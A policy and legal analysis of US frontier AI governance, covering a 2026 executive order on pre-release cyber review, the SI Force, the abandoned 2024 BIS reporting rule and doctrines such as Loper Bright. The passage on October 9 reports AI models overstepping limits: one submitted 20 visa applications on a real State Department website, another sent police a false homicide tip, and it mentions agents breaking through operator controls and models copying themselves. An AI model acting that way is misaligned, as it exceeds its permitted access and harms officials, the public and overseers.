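*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the process: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They first had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

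The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

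Under the order, the 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model before its public release. Some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe the 30 days as running before public release.

Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign that version on May 21 but canceled hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. PBS News suggested that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome in such a fast-moving industry.

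Trump included a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model longer than 30 days. The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

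The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

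### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Outsiders therefore do not know how capable a model must be to count as covered, or what happens if officials object to a release. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details.

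Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass or fail them. Secrecy is harder to defend for the terms of participation, such as who decides, how long a review may last and how a developer can respond to an adverse finding.

Under the APA, if an agency was required to publish a rule but didn't, it generally cannot use the rule against someone who lacked actual notice of its terms. But developers that take part in the review presumably know the terms, so this protection would mainly help a company that had never seen the framework.

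### GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a government review five weeks before the framework was due. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 and said it had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote. The preview was for a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access that day. Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

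The request went further than the order, which provides for the government to get access to a model before partners do and to choose those partners jointly with the developer. The order does not provide for officials to decide when the developer may release the model to the public. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline on June 26, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government might do to a developer that refused.

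The review was far quicker than an ordinary rulemaking, but the public learned little from it. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complained that no one knew what had made GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 the White House extended this approach from single releases to how developers run their companies. Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and set up board committees to evaluate the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and its text left open the possibility of making these steps law later, according to Rugaber,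 Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Five days later, Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, without saying what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its name follows an executive order that told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

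The SI Force made its boldest claim of authority on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on a real State Department website. Another Anthropic model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force said that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional." It cited the government's responsibility for national security and a memorandum of understanding with the developers, presumably the September accord. The task force named no statute and, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, did not explain what penalties a company would face.

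Within a week, the SI Force had adopted a charter and asked Michael to design the reporting process, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published detailed practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls, including keeping tamper-resistant logs and finding the root cause before restarting a system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary, so developers were free to ignore them. Developers also faced a reporting duty with no stated legal basis.

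The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies and the SI Force agreed on them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Microsoft, which the Center for American Progress counts among the companies developing frontier models, is not one of the six.

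Public pledges can still have legal consequences. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one could face a similar claim. But the claim would depend on the false statement, so a company that openly withdrew from the accord would be much safer.

### Why these arrangements are hard to challenge

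Trump could issue the June order without public comment because the APA governs agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency. The SI Force may not be one either. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit found that a White House task force on deregulation, made up of the vice president and senior officials, was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act because it had no substantial authority independent of the president. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury are clearly agencies, so a challenger would do better to sue over their actions.

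The challenger would usually need a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency's decision must be complete, and it must determine rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let a couple challenge an order to restore their building site because disobeying it exposed them to heavy daily fines.

A request to delay a model looks more like the letter in *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003). Commission staff told a manufacturer that they believed its sprinklers were hazardous and asked it to take corrective action voluntarily. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the company's suit because the letter imposed no legal duty, even though ignoring it could lead to a costly enforcement case. Similarly, OpenAI would not have broken any law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26.

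A challenger also needs standing, meaning an injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. OpenAI might have qualified, but it had agreed to the request and wanted a quick approval. Customers outside the preview had less to lose by suing, but they would have had to show that the government, rather than OpenAI's own caution, kept the model from them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who said federal officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts failed on this point. The Supreme Court found too little evidence linking that pressure to particular removals, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate.

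OpenAI's customers would have had better evidence, because the company publicly attributed the delay to the government. But a judge could only have ordered officials to withdraw their request, and OpenAI might have kept the preview small anyway. The customers would also have had only 12 days before the case began to look moot.

### When a request becomes a command

Judges can treat a "voluntary" program as mandatory when officials attach a penalty to refusing. In the closest precedent, *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the workplace safety agency told thousands of employers with high injury rates that it would inspect them, but that most could avoid inspection by joining a cooperative program with some requirements stricter than the law. The D.C. Circuit called the program's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures," held that the program was a rule, and canceled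 it because the agency had not taken public comment.

A developer could argue, citing Kessler's "tools at our disposal" remark to Congress, that the government has made the same offer, with an export-control letter as the threat instead of an inspection. But the safety agency had put its terms in writing, whereas no public document makes export controls a consequence of refusing review. The unpublished framework might show whether such a link exists. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA wrote the framework under a different authority, so ECRA's exemption should not protect it. The exemption would, however, protect most of an export-control letter sent after a refusal.

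The First Amendment offers another route, which does not require a final agency action. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done. Distributors pulled the books. The Supreme Court sided with the publishers, who had sued even though the notices had gone to the distributors.

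The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with the group and had offered one of them leniency on unrelated violations. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. They considered the regulator's tone, her power over the insurers, whether the insurers took her words as a threat, and whether she referred to adverse consequences.

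By those measures, the October 9 statement is fairly coercive. It says delay "will not be tolerated," and one of the people who wrote it runs an agency that can sue AI companies. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and officials who ask for a cybersecurity test or an incident report are not obviously trying to suppress anyone's views. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials made release depend on how a model answers political questions, which the Center for American Progress worries could happen.

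### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics on the left and right agree that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress points out that Congress never authorized this and that secrecy invites favoritism. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

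Londoño thinks formal licensing would also be a mistake but prefers it to the current arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, through an established process that Congress oversees. A developer facing an informal request has no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal.

A developer may lawfully release a model without permission until the government invokes some other power, so "licensing" overstates the legal position. But the term fairly describes what happened with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had finished the model and planned to release it, but waited until officials agreed.

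The main argument for the informal approach is speed. A test written into an ordinary rule could be obsolete before the rule took effect, but the NSA can change a classified benchmark as soon as a model shows a new ability. Early access also lets agencies and infrastructure operators fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use the model to find them. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point."

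This argument is persuasive for the tests themselves but much less so for decisions to hold a model back. In June, officials could have given OpenAI a written reason and an expiry date without lengthening the review. They could also publish the framework's procedures while keeping the benchmark secret. Formal rules could also keep pace if Congress settled the procedure once in a statute and let an agency update the technical thresholds quickly, much as BIS does for chips. Until Congress does so, the government depends on developers' cooperation, which it secures mainly through the threat of export controls.

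## The 2024 proposal to make AI developers report large training runs

Two years earlier, BIS had tried to make some of this cooperation a legal duty. On September 11, 2024, it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to require companies to report regularly on their largest training runs and computing clusters. President Biden had called for the reports in Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting them. BIS met that deadline with a one-time mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing models on this scale, and the proposal would have made the reporting a standing obligation. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, described the proposal as dry and procedural but said it would give BIS a great deal of important information.

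| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 0 |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS sends the one-time survey | 88 |
| September 11, 2024 | BIS publishes the proposal | 317 |
| October 11, 2024 | Comments close | 347 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes the order | 448 |

### What developers would have reported

A company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

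- training an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations;
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

Both thresholds came from the executive order. A cluster at the second threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would take about a month to finish a training run at the first. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a training-run threshold one-thousandth as high.

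Companies would have had to email the notifications by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

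The questions had to cover four subjects:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company did about them;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

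BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The agency could also ask about other subjects. The answers would be confidential, and companies would not need permission to train or release a model.

### The Defense Production Act

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry in support of national defense. Section 705 authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

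BIS reasoned that defense manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government had to know who was developing these models, how reliable they were and whether an attacker could disable them, and that it had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

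Several prominent Republicans had called this use of the act unlawful soon after Biden signed the order. According to Bullock, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued in its comment that the government should not use the act, an emergency statute, in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defense production. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time studies of particular industries, including a study of AI in 1994, whereas the new reports would continue indefinitely.

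Bullock replied that nothing in the act limits section 705 to emergencies or one-time surveys. Congress has also expanded the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act well outside weapons production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

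Bullock is persuasive on those points, but the purpose of the reports is a harder issue. Asking how a developer guards its weights fits the act fairly well if the Pentagon may depend on the model, but asking whether the model could copy itself has less to do with industrial capacity. When BIS announced the proposal, it also said the reports would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability." A challenger could have quoted that as evidence that the real aim was safety regulation. A judge might have upheld the reporting duty but rejected some of the questions, a risk that has grown since *Loper Bright*.

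The act exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking sections but requires at least 30 days of public comment and written responses to the comments. BIS allowed exactly 30 days. An agency can skip the prior comment period only if the regulation is temporary and the agency finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make the delay impracticable. Unlike ECRA, the act leaves the APA's judicial-review chapter in place, so a developer could have challenged the final rule under the ordinary standards.

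Bullock did not expect a lawsuit. A challenger would probably have to be one of the companies required to report, and none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

### What the commenters wanted

Developers mainly wanted changes to the proposal's terms. Bullock reports that Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information.

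Safety organizations wanted a broader rule. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, recommended fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). In *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS also proposed a voluntary channel, open to both employees and third parties such as outside evaluators.

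BIS could have made most of Anthropic's proposed changes quickly, since they required only new dates and wording. But moving to two reports a year would have made it easier for a company to release a model before BIS heard about it. A company with 50,000 H100s could finish a run at the threshold in about two months, so even under quarterly reporting it could start one just after filing a report and complete it before the next deadline. With reports only twice a year, it could also have released the model in that gap. In practice, companies plan runs of this size well in advance, which would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

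A chip registry would have taken much longer. BIS had given no hint of one in its proposal, so it would probably have had to publish a second proposal. A voluntary channel for employees would have been easier to add, because it would have imposed no duty on anyone and BIS could have opened it without a rule.

The definitions needed work because BIS set the cluster threshold in operations per second without stating how many bits each operation used. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but half as many at 8 bits, and developers train models at both bit lengths. The total processing performance (TPP) formula in BIS's chip controls avoids this ambiguity.

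BIS also left unclear how to count the operations in a training run. It defined training to include both the initial stage and later fine-tuning, but did not say whether a company should add the operations from each stage together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 4 × 10^25 in the second would exceed the threshold only if it added them. A commenter could have pointed out either problem in a few sentences before companies had to comply.

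### What became of the proposal

BIS never issued a final rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office (DLA Piper, 2025). The revocation did not affect section 705, so BIS could legally have continued, but the new administration did not want the rule. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the proposal was not yet in the regulations, so officials could abandon it by doing nothing.

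The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to BIS's survey regulations, but those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, their online edition. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 lists three main projects for BIS, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, but not the reporting rule. The rule is also missing from the department's entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, which covers actions completed in fiscal 2025. BIS may never have formally withdrawn it.

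The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 131 days between publishing the proposal and the change of president. It had needed 134 days to finish the survey regulations that the proposal would have amended. *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* proposed those regulations on March 3, 2015, and BIS published the final version on July 15. At the same pace, BIS would have finished the AI rule three days after the inauguration.

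The older survey power remains in the regulations. BIS has used section 705 to require answers from companies in other industries, and it could send AI developers another survey as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. But BIS has to know which companies to survey, while the proposal would have required companies to report without being asked. If the 2024 rule had been finalized, BIS would also have had a legal basis to demand, within 30 days, an account of the incidents behind the SI Force's October 2026 statement.

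### How BIS finished the connected-vehicle rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed a longer and more complicated rule during the same months. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) bans the import and sale of many cars and components with Chinese or Russian communications systems or self-driving software. BIS was concerned that either government could use this technology to collect data on Americans or control their cars remotely.

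BIS took comments twice. On March 1, 2024, it published an advance notice, an optional step before a proposal, with 35 questions and a list of six vehicle systems it might regulate. It received 57 comments, which generally urged it to focus on the systems that posed significant risks. On September 26, it published a 36-page proposal under the same title (2024), covering two systems, and received 101 comments. It published the final rule on January 16, 2025, 321 days after the advance notice and 112 days after the proposal.

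In response to the second round of comments, BIS left buses and trucks for a separate rule, since some commenters argued that the definitions did not suit commercial vehicles. It also reduced the information companies had to file each year, exempted parts for repairing older cars, and gave itself 60 days to answer requests for advice. The bans begin with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for most hardware, which gave carmakers time to find new suppliers.

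BIS moved this quickly partly because its legal tools were ready. The main emergency-powers statute is very broad, but a 2019 Trump order had already applied it to foreign communications technology. BIS explains that the order lets the Commerce Department restrict whole categories of technology. The 2021 regulations had already named the foreign adversaries. BIS also had an office that investigated transactions involving such technology, and BIS limited the rule to the two systems that worried it most.

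But the AI proposal had similar advantages. BIS had collected industry surveys for decades, at most 15 companies would have to report, and the executive order supplied the thresholds and the main questions. The proposal filled only six pages of the Federal Register. Even so, BIS published it 229 days after sending the survey. BIS took 209 days to get from the advance notice on cars to a much longer proposal, including a round of comments. The survey had already met Biden's deadline, which may have made the AI rule seem less urgent.

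If the AI rule had moved from proposal to publication as fast as the car rule, BIS would have published it on January 1, 2025. It still might not have lasted. One of Trump's first directives cast doubt on when the car rule would take effect, according to *BIS Issues the Final Connected Vehicles Rule* (Shenai, Hurewitz and colleagues, 2025). The car rule took effect as planned on March 17, the date given in Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025). But the car rule targeted Chinese suppliers under Trump's own order, while the AI rule would have rested partly on an order he had just revoked.

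### Was the comment period worth the time?

The comment period lasted a month. Judging by the two rules that BIS did finish, reading and answering the comments and getting the final rule approved would have added perhaps three more months. On the January 1 timetable, everything after the proposal would have taken 112 of 429 days, or about a quarter, and the rest of the time passed before the public saw the proposal. Skipping comments would have saved less than those 112 days, because BIS would still have had to finish the text and get it approved.

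In return, BIS would have had a chance to fix the ambiguous thresholds and would have built a record for a judge to review. That record would have mattered less than usual because the companies most likely to sue had accepted the basic idea. Fixing the thresholds would probably have justified a month's delay by itself, especially since BIS could have repeated its survey in the meantime.

The threshold was also becoming outdated. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by about 12% during a 30-day comment period, but by a factor of 3.3 over the 317 days that BIS took to publish the proposal. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," but Grok 3, which xAI released five months later, probably passed it.

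A threshold that has become too low does limited harm in a reporting rule, because companies mostly just send extra emails. It would do more harm in a licensing rule, which could hold up models that no longer posed an unusual risk. For reporting, a threshold that is too high is the more serious problem. An American company could have built a model as capable as DeepSeek's V3, whose training compute was far below the threshold, without telling BIS anything.

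BIS promised to update the thresholds but wrote them into the regulation, so each change would normally have required another comment period. But it could have revised the questions every quarter without a new rule, and asked about a new danger as soon as its staff learned of it.

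## Loper Bright, Learning Resources and agency readings of old statutes

The 2024 reporting proposal relied on a law from 1950. Until Congress passes a statute on frontier models, any agency that wants to regulate them must find its authority in a law written for something else. The Supreme Court has made that harder by ending deference to agencies' readings of statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024) and by developing the major questions doctrine, which divided the justices again in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026).

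### Chevron and the bubble

*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, which was named after *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), a case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution, but left unclear whether the term meant each piece of equipment or the whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a plant as if it sat under a single bubble, so only its total emissions counted.

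Suppose a steel plant installs a furnace that emits 100 tons of a pollutant a year and shuts down a boiler that emitted 120 tons. The furnace needs a permit if each piece of equipment counts as a source, but not if the whole plant counts as one source, because the plant's total emissions fall by 20 tons.

Under *Chevron*, a judge handled such a dispute in two steps:

1. If Congress had clearly answered the question, that answer controlled.
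2. If it had not, the judge had to accept the agency's answer as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge would have chosen a different one.

The EPA won because Congress had not chosen between the two meanings and the bubble reading was reasonable. A later administration could have switched to the stricter reading and also won, provided it explained the change.

### What Loper Bright ended and what it left

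The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring boat owners had to pay for the federal observers aboard. The six justices in the majority relied on the APA's text and also reasoned that many ambiguities in statutes are accidental and that judges are better than agencies at resolving them. A judge hearing the bubble case for the first time today would pick the best reading of "stationary source," and the EPA would lose if the judge preferred a different one from its own.

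Agencies kept several advantages:

- Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* respect, after a 1944 case.
- Congress can give an agency discretion, by letting it define a term, telling it to fill in the details of a program, or using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." The judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and explained its choice.
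- Decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law, including the one on the bubble.
- Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

The discretion Congress gives an agency matters most for a future AI law. The Loper Bright majority cites a nuclear safety statute that makes companies report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations." Congress could likewise let an agency define dangerous model capabilities, and the agency could then update the definition without a dispute over whether it had found the statute's single best meaning.

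### Two years in the lower courts

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 decisions from the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Judges accepted the agency's interpretation in 57% of them, compared with more than 70% in earlier studies of *Chevron* cases. The result depended heavily on how the judge saw the statute:

| How the judge resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
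|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* decision had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The text was clear | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The text was unclear, and the judge chose the best reading | 49 | 27 |
| All | 91 | 52 |

These categories are partly circular. A judge who finds that Congress left a choice to the agency has mostly decided to uphold the rule already, so an agency cannot raise its chances to 16 in 18 by claiming discretion. *Skidmore* respect seems to have made little difference. Judges considered it in 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, and agencies won eight of those.

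A general power to make rules does not by itself entitle an agency to deference, but a power that includes some discretion can, according to a panelist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. Courts can strike down a rule even when the mandate behind it is recent, if the agency goes beyond that mandate. In 2021 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to write rules against discrimination in broadband access. A federal appeals court struck down the resulting rule because the commission had exceeded its authority, according to Unwritten Law's *How Loper Bright Is Changing the Courts* (2026), a podcast from a group that litigates against agencies.

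Advocates disagree about what the 57% figure shows. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* describes a significant increase in judicial second-guessing. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) argues that judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their statutory authority, which was the purpose of the decision. The fall from the *Chevron* rate is only a rough measure of the decision's effect, because agencies probably wrote most of these rules while *Chevron* was still in force. They may do better with rules written for the new standard.

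### Late challenges and technical judgments

A second 2024 decision gave challengers more time. The usual deadline for suing a federal agency is six years. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees, and the government argued that the suit was too late. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the six years start when the rule first harms the challenger. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled the fee standard unlawful, 14 years after the Federal Reserve issued it, but left it in force during an appeal.

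A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a frontier AI rule from 2027. Congress can prevent this by setting a deadline that runs from the date of the rule, as it did with the Clean Air Act's 60-day limit.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) helps agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a Utah basin, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the board had said too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent and told judges to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes scientific or predictive judgments.

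An agency could cite *Seven County* to defend choosing a threshold of 10^26 operations over 10^25, or one biological test over another. It would still need a good record. The environmental law in that case requires only that officials study a project's effects, and judges may examine a rule that restricts what companies can do more closely. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court voted 5 to 4 to suspend an air-pollution rule because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection from the comments.

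### The major questions doctrine

Under *Loper Bright*, an agency wins if it has the best reading of the statute. To claim the largest powers, it also needs clear authorization from Congress under the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) says the doctrine is more likely to apply when an agency finds a sweeping new power in a long-standing law.

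The Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction." Earlier limits mostly relied on making each plant run more cleanly. In the Clean Power Plan, the EPA also counted shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar as a "system." The Court accepted that the word could cover this, but ruled 6 to 3 that such vague language did not authorize the EPA to decide how much coal power the country should use.

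A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules on student aid did not let the Education Department cancel $430 billion in loans. It had used similar reasoning against two pandemic measures.

### Learning Resources v. Trump

*Learning Resources* concerned the main emergency-powers statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. IEEPA allows the president to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country, and at one point 145% on most Chinese goods.

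On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. The majority reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, that Congress names duties explicitly when it lets a president impose them, and that none of the other powers listed with it raises revenue. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

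Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relies on the major questions doctrine. Roberts noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's half century, and that the government itself said the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. He also answered two arguments that the government would probably repeat in a case about AI.

The government argued first that Congress deliberately writes emergency laws broadly, so the doctrine should not apply to them. Roberts replied that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including one more than four decades old. Congress therefore has strong reason to be explicit when it grants such powers.

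The government also argued that courts should read foreign-affairs statutes generously. Roberts accepted that the president has some independent powers in foreign affairs and that Congress may want to give him flexibility there, but said that the Constitution gives the power to impose tariffs in peacetime to Congress alone. He left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign-affairs powers.

Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation settled the case without the major questions doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs have been a common way to regulate imports since the founding, and that court decisions from just before 1977 would have led Congress to understand the words that way. He also thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

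Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) suggests that companies fighting export restrictions can now invoke the major questions doctrine. They can, but lower courts do not have to follow the part of *Learning Resources* that applied the doctrine, because only three justices joined it. All six justices in the *West Virginia* majority have applied the doctrine to a domestic regulation, but only three of them applied it to the tariffs. A frontier AI rule would therefore face less risk from the doctrine if the government could present it as a foreign-affairs or national security measure.

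The ruling came more than a year after Trump announced the first tariffs. Lower courts had ruled against him but put their decisions on hold, so the government kept collecting the money, about $170 billion according to Arnold & Porter. By acting first, the executive branch can keep even an unlawful measure in force longer than a frontier model stays current.

### A testing rule under three old statutes

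Suppose an agency required developers to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before releasing it. It might rely on any of three laws:

| Statute | What it clearly allows | What the testing rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Demanding information, putting defense orders first, allocating scarce supplies | Making companies run new tests and hold back a civilian product |
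| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Stopping unfair or deceptive practices, writing rules that define them | Treating the release of an untested model as unfair |
| ECRA (2018) | Requiring licenses for exports | Treating a model's release as an export |

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which BIS used for its survey, is a strong basis for making developers report tests they have already run. It is a weak basis for ordering new tests, because a power to obtain information does not naturally include a power to make a company run experiments to produce it, and it is weaker still for delaying a release. The government could turn to section 101, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Flexible wording of that kind survives *Loper Bright*, but a judge would first ask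 whether a safety test is a condition on allocating anything. The section also restricts control of the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defense. Scarcity may be hard to show for an AI model, since a developer can serve copies of it to both the Pentagon and the public.

Under the major questions doctrine, a challenger would stress that the government appears never to have used the act to keep a consumer product off the market until it had been safety tested. The government would answer that the purpose is national defense. That might persuade the *Learning Resources* dissenters, but Roberts's opinion gives no special treatment to emergency laws.

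The FTC has the clearest authority to write a rule of some kind. Section 18 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it define unfair or deceptive practices "with specificity" and impose requirements to prevent them, which looks like the express delegation that *Loper Bright* preserved. Mandatory testing also has a precedent, because the FTC has required home insulation makers since 1979 to test their products and disclose how well they insulate.

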